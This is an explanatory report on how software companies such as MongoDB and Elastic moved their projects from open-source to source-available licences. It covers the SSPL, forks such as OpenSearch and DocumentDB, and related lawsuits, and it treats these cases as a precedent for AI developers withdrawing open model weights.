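# Corporate retreats from open-source licences as a precedent for abandoning open weights

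## Open licences, open weights and how a company can withdraw them

Open-source software is published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. Many of the most popular projects are each owned and run by a single company, and some of these companies have later moved their projects to more restrictive licences. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 such projects since 2018. Several AI developers now publish the trained parameters of their models, or "open weights", and face a similar choice about whether to continue. How far the software cases help to predict that choice depends on what an open licence commits a company to, which is less than many users assume.

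### Who owns the code and what a licence gives away

Code falls under copyright as soon as someone writes it, and by default only the owner may copy, change or distribute it, even after it is published. Open Source Guides' *Understanding the legal implications of open source* explains that users of GitHub, the code-hosting site, may view a public project that carries no licence and copy it within the site, but get no other rights. When employees write code as part of their regular duties, US law treats the employer as both author and owner, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire*. A company whose staff wrote an entire program therefore owns all of it. But an outside volunteer who contributes a fix keeps the copyright in that fix, unless the volunteer's own employer owns it.

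The usual standard for open-source licences is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). The Initiative, a non-profit, approves licences that meet ten criteria. Among other things, a licence must allow redistribution without a royalty, provide access to the source code, permit modified versions, and not discriminate against any person, group or "field of endeavor".

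Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 require little beyond keeping the copyright notices. A company may build and sell a closed product based on permissively licensed code. Copyleft licences, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, also require anyone who passes on a modified version to give the recipients its source code under the same licence.

The GPL's condition applies only when someone hands over a copy. A company that runs a modified program on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet hands over no copy, so the condition doesn't apply. *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk in which Richard Fontana, an open-source lawyer at IBM, described this gap and said that copyleft code becomes equivalent to permissive code for a service of this kind. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General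 Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPL, narrows the gap by requiring anyone who modifies the program and lets others use it over a network to offer those users the modified source.

The AGPL thus puts a duty on companies that sell access to software, but it does not bar anyone from any line of business, and the Open Source Initiative approved it in 2008. It affirms an unlimited right to run the unmodified program, so a cloud company may sell access to AGPL software against its author's wishes, and the network clause requires the company to offer source code only if it has changed the program. A licence that banned competing hosting would fail the sixth criterion of the Open Source Definition, which forbids closing off a line of business. The Initiative's board applied this reasoning to Elastic, a maker of search software, after Elastic chose terms meant to keep cloud companies from selling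 its product as a service. In *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, the board accepted that such terms might suit a company's business but objected to Elastic's presenting them as open.

Licences of this kind are called "source-available". They let outsiders read the code, and often change and share it, but restrict some uses, typically commercial ones that compete with the owner. Riehle (2025), in *The new coming relicensing scare?*, prefers the name "non-compete licenses". He reports that they attract users as effectively as open-source licences do, though he relies partly on assurances from companies that use these licences.

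### How relicensing works

Relicensing means issuing new versions of a product under a different licence from earlier versions. The company first needs adequate rights in all the code it intends to ship. Its employees' work presents no difficulty. It can obtain adequate rights in outsiders' work in two main ways.

One is a contributor licence agreement, a contract that outsiders accept before the project takes their code. HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing cloud servers, used a typical one. According to the summary in HashiCorp's *Contributor License Agreement*, contributors cannot later withdraw permission to use their work, and the company may use it in commercial products. The legal text grants HashiCorp a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence, including the right to sublicense, which means passing rights on to others on its own terms. Contributors still own what they wrote.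 Fontana objects that such agreements can create an asymmetry in which everyone receives the rights in the public licence, but only the company may also sell the combined code on proprietary terms.

The other route is a permissive licence, which gives a company much the same freedom without a separate contract. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) lets anyone who modifies a program, whether its owner or an outsider, put different terms on the modifications or on the modified work as a whole, provided that the old notices stay in place. Under a copyleft licence, outside contributions can block a change of terms. If contributors have signed no agreement, the company must find them and get their consent, or remove their code. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, took from 2001 to 2006 to relicense its software.

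Foster and Germonprez (2026), in *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source*, suggest that organisations worried about sudden changes may prefer projects without contributor agreements. This advice is sound for copyleft projects, but the lack of an agreement offers little protection when the licence is permissive. A permissive licence already lets the owner put new work under new terms, as the lawyer Mitchell (2022) explains in *Switching Open Software Terms*.

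Once it has the rights, the company publishes its next version with a new licence file. Mitchell (2023), in *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”*, stresses that the change covers only the new work, and that anyone may go on using, sharing and changing earlier releases under their old terms. Apache 2.0 and the AGPL both state that their grants are irrevocable. The MIT licence does not, but Mitchell reports that lawyers he has consulted think it hard or practically impossible to revoke an MIT grant, partly because nobody could track down every copy. He wonders whether that will hold as more software reaches users through a few central repositories, and whether a large company might one day send a competitor a revocation notice simply to cause delay. As of 2023 he knew of no owner that had made revocation part of its licensing approach.

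Suppose a company publishes version 5.0 of a database under Apache 2.0, and then version 5.1 under a licence that forbids competing hosting. A small firm that sells access to 5.0 may keep running it indefinitely, modify it, charge customers for it and give copies away. But it no longer receives the company's later work, including new features and security fixes, unless it accepts the new terms. It cannot copy a fix from 5.1 into its own version and keep selling the service, because the new licence covers that fix. Apache 2.0 also grants no general trademark rights, so it does not let the firm trade under the database's name.

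The firm can write its own repairs, or join with others to do so. A fork is a project that starts from a copy of existing code and develops independently. (GitHub also uses the word for the temporary copies developers make to propose changes; Foster calls those "social forks" and the independent kind "hard forks".) Every open-source licence allows forks, but few people have the staff and money to maintain one. Foster found lasting forks after only three of the relicensing events she examined, at Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, which makes a database of the same name. Fontana thinks the cost usually makes the right to fork impractical.

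Riehle argues that the mere possibility of a successful fork discouraged companies from raising prices on users who had come to depend on their software. In his view, a source-available licence weakens that restraint. If the company later ends free use altogether, users are left with an ageing version whose licence makes it hard to build a community around a fork.

### Why companies open their code, and what hosting changed

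A company usually gives its code away to reach more users. Developers can download the product and try it without negotiating a price or asking a manager, and some of them later work for firms that pay for it. The right to fork makes customers who build on the product somewhat more trusting, since they can continue with their own version if the owner behaves badly. Free use also helps with hiring because more engineers already know the product.

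Companies that release free code earn money from what they sell alongside it. Goodwin's *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024), a law firm's guide for software companies, lists paid support, closed versions with premium features, and hosting. Many companies choose "open core", in which the basic program is free and the additions cost money. Others use "dual licensing", in which they release the program under a copyleft licence and sell a different licence to businesses that cannot accept the copyleft duties. Free software can also help a firm that profits from related hardware or services, because customers who pay nothing for the program have more to spend on them.

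Large cloud companies upset this arrangement by hosting other firms' software, which means running it on their own machines and selling access to it. GitHub's *What’s up with these new not-open source licenses?* explains that many customers want to buy all their computing from one supplier, so they take the database from the cloud company that already supplies their servers. The cloud company then has the first relationship with the user, and the company that wrote the database loses its chance to turn a free user into a paying one. Foster and Germonprez add that the host earns its return from scale, integration and support, so it doesn't need to own the software. Because the host often has far more resources than the owner, it can win customers with code that the owner pays to develop.

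None of this breaches the open-source licences, which the companies chose and which permit commercial hosting. The balance between the benefits of free distribution and its cost changed. Foster traces a sequence in which investors worry about profits, the company restricts its licence to make rivals' hosting harder, and users who object may then fork the software. In a passage that Foster quotes, Riehle argued in 2023 that companies abandon open source once a product has matured and they need the goodwill less urgently. Owners tend to describe the same events as a matter of fairness. *Freeriding and Rebellion*, a later study by Foster and Germonprez of the Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis cases, concludes that owners used accusations of freeriding to justify changing the terms unilaterally.

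### What open weights are

An AI language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. A model has open weights when the developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, train it further for a particular task or, if the licence allows, sell access to it. A closed model such as Claude or GPT stays on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and others use it through an app or a paid interface.

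Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the full code that produced the model, so recipients can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) therefore reserves "open source" for models that also come with their data and training code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum, on which the chip-maker Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between open-weight and open-source models because Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all. Fontana is more critical, and regards "open source" as a signal without substance in most discussion of AI models.

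Open weights are also released under licences, which vary as software licences do. Lambert lists the MIT licence for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Apache 2.0 for Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Other developers write their own terms, which may limit uses, require visible branding or oblige large businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Lambert does not count these as open-source licences and notes that courts have tested few of them.

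### Three ways to retreat

Relicensing is the most visible way for a company to withdraw. Outsiders can still obtain the next version, but its licence excludes uses that the old one allowed. Because the new licence is public, users and rivals can see at once what they have lost.

A company can also keep the licence and publish less, or publish later. Puppet, a tool for configuring large numbers of computers, remains under Apache 2.0. Its owner, Perforce, announced in late 2024 that it would update the public code less often, and that code is now several releases behind Perforce's own version. Users responded by creating a fork, OpenVox, in January 2025. Buoyant, the company behind the networking tool Linkerd, kept publishing source code but from February 2024 provided packaged stable versions only to its customers. By October it reported that its recurring revenue had doubled and it had become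 profitable. Linkerd belongs to a neutral foundation, an arrangement that usually guards against such decisions, but Buoyant employed all of its maintainers. Foster and Germonprez use both cases to show that an unchanged licence is weak evidence of unchanged access.

The remaining option is to keep the next version private. Neo4j, a database company, did this in 2018 when it moved its enterprise edition to a commercial licence and stopped publishing the source. A free community edition stayed under the GPL. An open licence gives users little protection against this. As Mitchell observes, the common open licences contain no promise to keep working on a project, let alone to release future work on particular terms. Copyleft can stop a company from distributing outsiders' code in a closed version without their permission, but it cannot oblige the company to release anything.

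An AI developer has the same three options. It can attach new conditions to its next set of weights, release smaller or older models while selling the best one, or publish no successor. In each case, people who downloaded an earlier model under a permissive licence keep their copies and their rights, but they can no longer count on getting newer models on the same terms.

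## MongoDB, 2018: a licence written to stop rival hosting

MongoDB makes a database of the same name, which stores records as documents of varying shape instead of rows in fixed tables. In October 2018 the company moved the free edition from the AGPL to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Hosting companies could still sell access to the database, but only on a condition that few were likely to accept. Elastic and Redis later adopted the SSPL too.

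### A listed company with a growing hosted service

MongoDB released its database in 2009 and listed its shares on Nasdaq in October 2017. A year later its sales were growing fast, but it had never made a profit. MongoDB (2018) reported revenue of $65.0 million for the quarter to 31 October 2018, up 57% from a year earlier. The company reported revenue of $253.8 million for the full year to January 2019, under the accounting standard it was then replacing. Its net loss for that year was $99.0 million, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report US-listed companies file with their regulator.

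The company gave away a basic edition, Community Server, to win over developers. It earned most of its money from Enterprise Advanced, a subscription to a closed edition with management tools and support. But that subscription's share of revenue fell from 65% to 56% in two years, while the share from Atlas, MongoDB's hosted service launched in June 2016, rose from 1% to 7% and then to 23%. Atlas ran on the clouds of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft, so the companies best placed to sell a rival MongoDB service were also its suppliers. On 1 November 2018, two weeks after the licence change, MongoDB bought a smaller competitor, mLab, which ran a hosted database service and brought about 4,200 customers.

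### What section 13 requires of a host

MongoDB started from the text of the GPL and made its only substantive change in section 13, which is also where the AGPL has its network clause. The two clauses differ in what triggers them and how much code they cover.

The AGPL's clause applies only to those who modify the program, and covers only the modified program. Section 13 of the SSPL, which MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* quotes in full, applies to anyone who makes the program's functionality available to third parties as a service, whether or not they have modified it. They must publish the source code of the program and of every other program they use to provide the service, free of charge to everyone and under the SSPL.

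Consider a company that runs an unmodified copy of MongoDB for paying customers. A customer orders a database through a web page, and the host's own software then sets up a machine, watches it for faults, makes nightly backups and installs upgrades. If the host uses a version released before the change, it need not publish anything, because it has not altered the database. If it uses a later version, it must publish the database's code along with:

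- the web page and any other user interface;
- the programming interfaces through which customers' own software controls the service;
- the automation and management software;
- the monitoring software;
- the backup software;
- the storage and hosting software.

The published code must be complete enough for a user to run a copy of the service. The host would therefore be giving its competitors most of what sets its service apart. It might also be unable to comply, for example because it bought its monitoring software from a supplier and has no right to republish it under the SSPL. Otherwise, it could buy a commercial licence from MongoDB, stay on an old version or stop offering the service.

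Eliot Horowitz, MongoDB's co-founder and chief technology officer, denied that the clause covered a host's entire computing stack. In the discussion after his request for approval, Horowitz (2018), in *Approval*, pointed out that the SSPL kept the GPL's exceptions for system libraries and for general-purpose tools that a host uses unmodified. He conceded that drawing a precise line was difficult.

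The clause placed a much smaller burden on other users. A retailer that keeps its online catalogue in MongoDB is not offering MongoDB as a service, so it has nothing to publish. Horowitz (2019) argued that such users were better off than before, because a company can tell what it uses a database for more easily than whether it has "modified" the software in the legal sense. The wording was also harder for hosts to avoid. Lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech noted that it appeared to target companies that put a thin layer of their own software in front of MongoDB so that customers never dealt with the database directly.

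### In force on the day of the announcement

MongoDB (2018) announced the SSPL on 16 October and applied it to every version of Community Server released after that day, including patches for earlier versions. Existing releases stayed under the AGPL. The rule on patches mattered because many businesses stay on an older version for years and install only its fixes. A business that had approved the AGPL but not the SSPL could not install the next security fix.

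Percona, which distributes its own edition of MongoDB's database and sells support for it, objected two days later. In *Percona Statement on MongoDB Community Server License Change*, Zaitsev (2018) accepted that MongoDB was within its rights as the copyright holder but complained about the lack of notice. Many organisations review a new licence before they allow staff to use it, which can take weeks, and in the meantime they would have no access to patches. He thought MongoDB should have published the licence first and set a later date for the switch. Percona had a commercial interest, but the problem he described was real and MongoDB could easily have avoided it. Horowitz told the Open Source Initiative's reviewers that he understood the concern about using the licence before they had examined it, but his only explanation was that this had been "necessary for us as a public company".

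MongoDB gave much the same reasons in its announcement and its FAQ. It said that cloud vendors could capture the value of an open-source project while giving little or nothing back, and that it had spent about $300 million on research and development over the preceding decade. It also said that some organisations, which it did not name, had begun to "test the boundaries" of the AGPL, and that it preferred issuing a clearer licence to going to court.

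Horowitz was more direct with the Initiative, writing that the AGPL had failed to change cloud providers' behaviour partly because it applied only to modified software, and that the SSPL removed that limit. The change was therefore more than a clarification, because it gave a large new duty to hosts that had been complying with the AGPL by running MongoDB unmodified.

Seeing the hosts' code was also probably not MongoDB's main aim. The company told investors in its annual report that the AGPL and the SSPL both made its software less appealing to cloud vendors who might profit from it without a licence from MongoDB. Horowitz denied that the company was trying to sell more commercial licences for the database itself, since its business was focused on Atlas and on subscriptions that included closed software. His denial is plausible given how fast Atlas was growing, but it also suggests that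 MongoDB had most to gain if other hosts stayed away.

### The attempt to have the SSPL approved

MongoDB submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative on the day it took effect, and discussion followed on a public mailing list. Horowitz presented the SSPL as an overdue extension of copyleft. He argued that when the GPL was written, programmers combined code by linking it into a single program, and the GPL's conditions covered that whole program. Because programmers now combine separate programs that exchange messages over a network, he argued, copyleft should extend to the programs that together make up a service.

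Critics on the list answered that the SSPL burdened cloud hosting far more than any other use, and so breached the Open Source Definition's sixth criterion, which bars discrimination against fields of endeavour. Horowitz replied that the rules were the same for everyone and only their effects differed, as under the AGPL. Under the ninth criterion, a licence must not restrict other software distributed alongside the licensed program. Horowitz argued that the SSPL imposed conditions on other software without restricting its use, and that the GPL's conditions also applied to code linked to a GPL program.

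Some critics also doubted that any host could comply. This weakened his first reply, because a condition that no host can meet has the same effect as a ban on hosting.

Horowitz (2018) responded on 21 November with a second version that excluded system libraries and major components such as the operating system. It also allowed a host to publish supporting programs under another recognised open-source or free licence if the host had no right to put them under the SSPL. In February 2019 he proposed a narrower trigger that would cover only services with substantially the same purpose or features as MongoDB, or whose software drew its value primarily from MongoDB. These changes would have made compliance easier for a willing host, but the host would still have had to publish much of the software behind its service.

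The concessions did not win over enough of the list, and Horowitz (2019) withdrew the licence from review on 9 March, saying that he still believed it met the definition but lacked the consensus needed for approval. MongoDB kept the SSPL and now acknowledges in its FAQ that the Initiative does not consider the software open source. Horowitz had planned to adopt the second version only if the Initiative approved it. The FAQ still contains the October 2018 text of section 13, so hosts seem never to have received the concessions.

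Losing open-source status made MongoDB less available to Linux users. Most people install free software on Linux through a distribution, a collection of programs that a project or company has assembled and checked, and some distributions are strict about licences. Debian, Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux all dropped MongoDB after the change, according to WordDisk's *Server Side Public License*. Users could still download it from MongoDB's website. The company warned investors in its annual report that developers might hesitate to adopt software under a licence that no court had interpreted and the Open Source Initiative had not approved.

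### Why rivals copied the interface

In 2019, AWS launched a competing service, Amazon DocumentDB, which responds to the same commands as MongoDB but is a different database. It now has tens of thousands of customers, according to *AWS joins the DocumentDB project to build interoperable open source document database*. AWS may have begun work on it before October 2018, so the SSPL was not necessarily the cause. But a compatible substitute was well suited to the situation the SSPL created.

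An application communicates with a database through a driver, a library that turns the application's requests into messages in a fixed format called the wire protocol. If another database accepts those messages and returns the expected answers, it can replace MongoDB with little or no change to the application. MongoDB publishes its drivers under Apache 2.0, so developers can keep using them with any compatible database. A company that writes such a database from scratch uses none of MongoDB's server code, so it has no obligations under section 13.

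Anyone could legally have forked the last AGPL release, but the fork's maintainers would have had to keep pace with a company that employed 335 people in research and development in January 2019. The fork would also have stayed under the AGPL, so a cloud company that changed it to work with its own storage systems would have had to offer customers the modified source. MongoDB already took a broad view of what the AGPL covered. A company that wrote its own database could keep its code private, which was probably worth the extra engineering for a business as large as AWS.

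Percona's knowledge of the code made it an obvious candidate to lead a fork, but it had little reason to do so. It mainly serves customers who run the database themselves, and section 13 places no obligations on them. Zaitsev expected from the start that Percona's edition would move to the SSPL along with MongoDB's. The arrangement was still in place in 2026, when *The open way of Percona Search for MongoDB* (Szulgo, 2026) introduced a Percona distribution of MongoDB's search engine. Percona describes its MongoDB software as source-available.

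An imitator has to keep up with a product that someone else controls. AWS's *Amazon DocumentDB engine version release notes* show that AWS was still extending its support for MongoDB's query operations in September 2026, in a version meant to be compatible with MongoDB 8.0. Smaller companies could not easily have done all this work alone. They reduced it by building on PostgreSQL, an established open-source database that already handles data storage. FerretDB, a company launched in 2021, makes software that accepts MongoDB's protocol and stores the data in PostgreSQL.

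In January 2025, Microsoft made this easier by releasing the code of DocumentDB, an engine that adds document features to PostgreSQL (Microsoft, 2025). This DocumentDB is separate from Amazon's product of the same name. For version 2.0, FerretDB rebuilt its software on Microsoft's engine, which does the database work while FerretDB's own code translates the protocol.

### A patent suit and a shared alternative

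MongoDB sued FerretDB in a Delaware federal court on 23 May 2025. In *Building for Developers—Not Imitators* (2025), the company accused FerretDB of misleading developers by calling its product a replacement for MongoDB, when FerretDB acknowledged that some features were missing. It also accused FerretDB of infringing patents on processing complex queries and on the reliability of write operations. The suit involves four patents and followed warning letters in November 2023 and May 2025, according to a machine-written summary of the complaint from Ex Parte. GreyB's case tracker, *Mongodb, Inc. V. Ferretdb Inc*, lists the suit as open.

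In its public statement, MongoDB did not accuse FerretDB of breaching the SSPL. A software licence sets terms for people who use the owner's code, but a patent can cover a method even when a rival has written its own code. Rivals that copied the interface therefore avoided the licence but were still exposed to patent claims. If MongoDB wins, other compatible databases that process queries in similar ways may also be at risk.

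Larger companies backed the open-source DocumentDB despite the suit. In August 2025 the project joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that acts as a neutral host for shared software. The Linux Foundation (2025) said the project would stay under the permissive MIT licence and aim to establish an open standard for databases of this type. VentureBeat's *AWS, Microsoft and Google unite behind Linux Foundation DocumentDB database* reported that AWS and Google had joined Microsoft in supporting it. AWS also took a seat on its technical steering committee. Microsoft already had a hosted MongoDB-compatible service, which it relaunched in November 2025 as Azure DocumentDB. Microsoft's *Azure DocumentDB is Now Generally Available* (2025) describes the service as based on the open-source project.

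The SSPL thus made MongoDB's own code unattractive to host but left room for substitutes. MongoDB's hosted business has still grown, and MongoDB (2025) reported that Atlas supplied 75% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2025. But the three cloud companies on which Atlas runs now jointly develop an alternative, DocumentDB. Version 1.0 became generally available in November 2026, and InfoQ's *Open Source DocumentDB 1.0 Reaches General Availability* (2026) reports that most MongoDB drivers, tools and queries work with it unchanged. Its MIT licence lets any company host it without publishing the software that runs the service.

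## Elastic, 2018 to 2024: a promise, a licence change and a return

Elastic makes Elasticsearch, which businesses use to search their websites, application logs and security data, and Kibana, which charts the results. In 2021 it stopped releasing new versions of either under Apache 2.0 and offered MongoDB's SSPL as one of two replacements. Unlike MongoDB, Elastic had told its users that it would never do this. Its old code was also under a permissive licence, so Amazon could fork it without having to publish its own changes.

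### What Elastic said in 2018

At the start of 2018 Elastic offered a set of add-ons called X-Pack, which covered security, monitoring, alerts and machine learning. Some were free and others required a subscription, but outsiders could not read the code of any of them. Shay Banon, the creator of Elasticsearch and Elastic's chief executive at the time, announced in *Doubling Down on Open* (2018) that the company would publish all the code.

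Elastic put its X-Pack add-ons in the same public repository as Elasticsearch, but under its own source-available terms, the Elastic License. Elastic's *The Opening of X-Pack* acknowledged that this did not make X-Pack open source. From version 6.3, the company also bundled the add-ons into the standard download. People who wanted only open-source code could choose a separate Apache 2.0 download.

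Banon wrote of the code that was already open, "All existing Apache 2.0-licensed code maintains the same license, nothing changes." The sentence comes from a list of what would happen in version 6.3, and it does not rule out a later change. Banon also wrote about the longer term, "We will remain an open source company", but he did not promise there that the code would never change licence.

A companion page called "We Opened X-Pack" did contain that promise. AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, a blog post from January 2021, quotes the page as saying that Elastic had not changed the licence of any of its Apache 2.0 code, "and we never will". AWS was Elastic's opponent in court, so it had reason to pick the most damaging line. But the post also reports that Elastic added a footnote to the page after the 2021 change, saying that "circumstances have changed". Elastic could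 have argued that it had literally kept its word, because the earlier releases stayed under Apache 2.0, but the footnote reads more like an admission that the promise no longer held.

Elastic gave a similar assurance on its user forum, after a complaint that it had moved an experimental vector-search feature from Apache 2.0 to the Elastic License. In the thread, *Vector Modules going Apache->XPack License (despite community help)*, the company replied that moving a finished feature like this would be wrong and that it had never done so. Users therefore had good reason to expect the core code to stay open, though the licence did not require Elastic to keep it open.

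### The quarrel with Amazon

AWS began selling a hosted version called Amazon Elasticsearch Service in 2015. Apache 2.0 allowed AWS to host the software but did not cover the name. Banon said on the Changelog podcast episode *Elasticsearch is open source, again* that he took out a loan to register the Elasticsearch trademark before he released the first version, covering both downloadable software and software sold as a service.

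Amazon's chief technology officer announced the service in a since-deleted tweet that described it as a partnership with Elastic. Banon said there was no partnership. By his account, many customers assumed that Elastic ran or backed Amazon's service, and some blamed Elastic when it performed badly. He said Elastic spent years trying to persuade AWS to change the name.

AWS objected to Elastic's bundling of X-Pack. In *Keeping Open Source Open* (2019), AWS vice president Adrian Cockcroft wrote that Elastic had been mixing proprietary code into the project since June 2018 and that neither the release notes nor the documentation made clear which code was which. A developer might unknowingly breach the licence by fixing a bug in the proprietary part. Cockcroft said that AWS had offered to devote significant resources to an unmixed version and that Elastic had declined.

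In March 2019, AWS, working with Expedia and Netflix, released Open Distro for Elasticsearch, which combined Elastic's Apache 2.0 code with free additions, including security features like those Elastic sold by subscription. AWS wrote that it did not intend to fork the project and would send its improvements to Elastic. InfluxData, a database company facing similar pressure from cloud providers, disagreed in *AWS intends for their new project to be an Elasticsearch fork*. For the next two years AWS built on Elastic's releases and submitted changes to the main project, so Open Distro was not a fork in the usual sense. But it gave AWS replacements for several of Elastic's paid features, which made a later fork easier.

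Banon answered in Elastic's *On "Open" Distros, Open Source, and Building a Company* that Amazon had asked for preferential treatment and Elastic had told it to submit its changes like everyone else. He also said that code copied from Elastic's commercial features had ended up in Amazon's distribution. A joint statement by Elastic, Amazon and the German firm floragunn in September 2022 at least partly confirmed this. In it, floragunn acknowledged that its product Search Guard had used Elastic's code in breach of copyright. Amazon had included some of the disputed code in its own products, and removed it from current versions after learning of Elastic's lawsuit. The statement does not suggest that Amazon had known where the code came from.

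Elastic sued Amazon over the trademark on 27 September 2019. According to TechTarget, Elastic argued in its complaint that customers were likely to think it sponsored or approved both the hosted service and Open Distro. AWS denied all wrongdoing.

### The two licences of 2021

In January 2021 Banon announced in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that Elastic would move the Apache 2.0 code of Elasticsearch and Kibana to a choice of the SSPL or the Elastic License. The change would cover all maintained branches and take effect with the next release, version 7.11. Releases up to 7.10 kept their Apache 2.0 licence. Elastic gave some warning, whereas MongoDB had switched on the day of its announcement.

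Only people who built the programs from source code had this choice. LWN's *Banon* (2021) reported that Elastic's ready-made downloads came under the Elastic License alone. Elastic said that over 90% of new downloads were already under that licence, so most people who simply ran the software saw no change in their terms.

The Elastic License was at first quite restrictive. Elastic's *License Change Clarification* explained that it barred people from selling the products as a service, redistributing them, unlocking paid features without a subscription, or running modified versions in production. Elastic considered replacing it with a licence whose restrictions would lapse after three to five years, when the code would revert to Apache 2.0. It dropped the idea of an automatic return to open source but loosened the other terms. Version 2.0 of the licence, which SPDX's *Elastic License 2.0* (2021)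 dates to 3 February, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the software unless they:

- provide it to others as a hosted or managed service that gives users access to a substantial set of its features;
- disable or get round the licence keys that protect paid features;
- remove or obscure licensing, copyright or other notices.

Elastic published examples of where the first of these limits falls. A company may use Elasticsearch to run the search box on its own website, and a contractor may install it for a client's internal use. A company may not sell a service that lets customers work directly with most of Elasticsearch's programming interfaces and Kibana's screens. A firm may run the software on customers' behalf if the customers have no access to it. For cases where customers can reach substantial parts of it, Elastic said only that this "may not be permitted" and invited the firm to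 get in touch.

The Elastic License banned hosts from offering a competing service, while the SSPL allowed one if the host published the software behind it. A host that would not publish its software needed an agreement with Elastic. According to VentureBeat's *Elastic CEO reflects on Amazon spat, license switch, and the principles*, Google and Alibaba already offered hosted Elasticsearch in partnership with the company.

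### Whether Elastic needed to do it

Banon's first announcement gave much the same reason as MongoDB had, and added that hosting by cloud providers diverted money that would have gone into development. It mentioned the misuse of Elastic's trademarks only briefly. Within days he published a second post, *Amazon: NOT OK*, which blamed AWS directly. He later told Changelog that the first post had been a mistake because it was not explicit about the reason for the change.

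Critics answered that Elastic was in no danger. DeVault (2021), in *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic*, noted that the company had taken in about half a billion dollars the previous year, apparently meaning sales, not profit, and accused it of seeking a monopoly. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site on Amazon's cloud business, suggested that Elastic had been happy to benefit from AWS's marketing and objected only once it had to produce returns for shareholders. Elastic listed its shares in October 2018. The timing of the lawsuit fits this account, but it equally fits Banon's claim that he first spent years trying to settle the matter privately.

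Elastic did not dispute that it was doing well. Banon asked who would stand up to Amazon if "a successful company and leader in the market" did not. This position is coherent, since a rival's use of a company's name can be wrong even when the company is thriving. But it means Elastic did not change its licence to survive. It could claim at most that other companies' hosting of its software left it with less to invest.

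The charge of bad faith was harder to answer. DeVault pointed out that Elasticsearch had 1,573 contributors who had trusted Elastic with their work, and he blamed the contributor agreement they had signed, calling it a loophole. The agreement probably mattered less than he thought, since Apache 2.0 already allowed the change. The board of the Open Source Initiative made the same moral complaint without relying on the agreement. It said that outsiders had donated their time believing they were adding to a public resource, and that Elastic had now built their work into a proprietary product.

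Elastic replied that little would change in practice. It would keep the code public, continue developing it in the open and not charge for anything that had been free. These assurances mattered to users who cared mainly about price and access, but did not help people who had relied on the licence itself. The blogger gouthamve observed that many small companies had built businesses on Elasticsearch, some by hosting it, because they expected it to stay under Apache 2.0. The new terms restricted those companies as much as they did Amazon.

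The Initiative's other complaint, that Elastic presented its new terms as open, was only partly fair. Elastic conceded that the SSPL was not an open-source licence and stopped using the term for the two products, but it kept calling them "free and open", which closely resembles the established term "free and open source". Mitchell (2021), in *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong*, thought the Initiative's attack was misdirected and left a mess.

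About a year after the change, Banon gave VentureBeat a narrower reason for it. He said that Amazon had been fully entitled to host Elasticsearch, but that its use of the name confused customers. The trademark suit was moving too slowly, he said, so he changed the licence to speed things up. In 2024 he told Changelog that hosting "was never the issue". This is hard to reconcile with his announcement of January 2021, which said that the change would restrict cloud providers from offering the software as a service. The dispute over the name was real, and Elastic had sued over it well before the licence change, but a ban on all unlicensed hosting was much broader than that dispute with one company required. More likely Elastic wanted both to end the confusion and to keep its later work out of rivals' services.

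### How OpenSearch began and the trademark case ended

About a week after Elastic announced the licence change, AWS said it would fork Elasticsearch from version 7.10, the last under Apache 2.0, and keep that licence. The change did not affect the 18 versions AWS already offered, so AWS could keep running its service while it prepared the fork.

No comparable fork of MongoDB had appeared, partly because the AGPL required modified source to be shared, while Elastic's Apache 2.0 code carried no such duty. AWS also had more than five years' experience of running Elasticsearch and had already written features for Open Distro. Much of the underlying search technology came from Lucene, a library that belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, not Elastic. AWS said it had made more than 230 contributions to Lucene in 2020.

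In April 2021 AWS introduced the fork as OpenSearch, and version 1.0 followed in July. AWS aimed to make OpenSearch respond to applications the same way as Elasticsearch 7.10.2, so that developers could switch without rewriting their software. Some other users also moved away from Elasticsearch. Crate.io, which makes a database built on Elasticsearch code, said in February 2021 that it would switch to a fully open-source fork.

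On 8 September 2021 AWS renamed its hosted service Amazon OpenSearch Service, according to a note it added to *New*, its original announcement of Open Distro. The two companies notified the court on 30 November that they had settled, as an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021) records. They announced the settlement in February 2022. AWS agreed not to use "Elasticsearch" in the names of its services or projects, but the companies kept the other terms private, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Elastic settles trademark lawsuit against Amazon's cloud unit* (2022). From then on, Elastic's service was the only one sold as Elasticsearch on Amazon's cloud.

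AWS gave up the name before it settled the lawsuit. This supports Banon's view that the fork resolved the dispute, since AWS was now selling a different product and had less reason to keep the old name. But the pending lawsuit may also have influenced AWS's choice, and no public evidence separates the two effects.

### The return to open source, and whether the change had worked

In late August 2024 Banon, by then chief technology officer, announced that Elastic would add the AGPL as a third option alongside the SSPL and the Elastic License. He wrote in a post titled "Elasticsearch Is Open Source. Again!" that the software could be called open source again. According to APMdigest's *Elastic Announces Open Source License for Elasticsearch and Kibana Source Code*, the AGPL applied only to the source code of the free features, and the ready-made downloads kept their existing terms.

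Elastic denied that it was correcting a mistake. Banon wrote that the 2021 change had been painful but "it worked". He said that he had expected it to lead to a fork with a different name, that Amazon was now fully committed to that fork, and that customers were no longer confused. He added that relations with AWS had improved so much that AWS had named Elastic a partner of the year.

He was right about the name. The survival of OpenSearch does not count against him here, because a lasting fork kept the two products distinct. Later in 2021 Elastic had already said it was glad that Amazon had made the fork and committed to renaming its service, so he did not invent this aim after the event.

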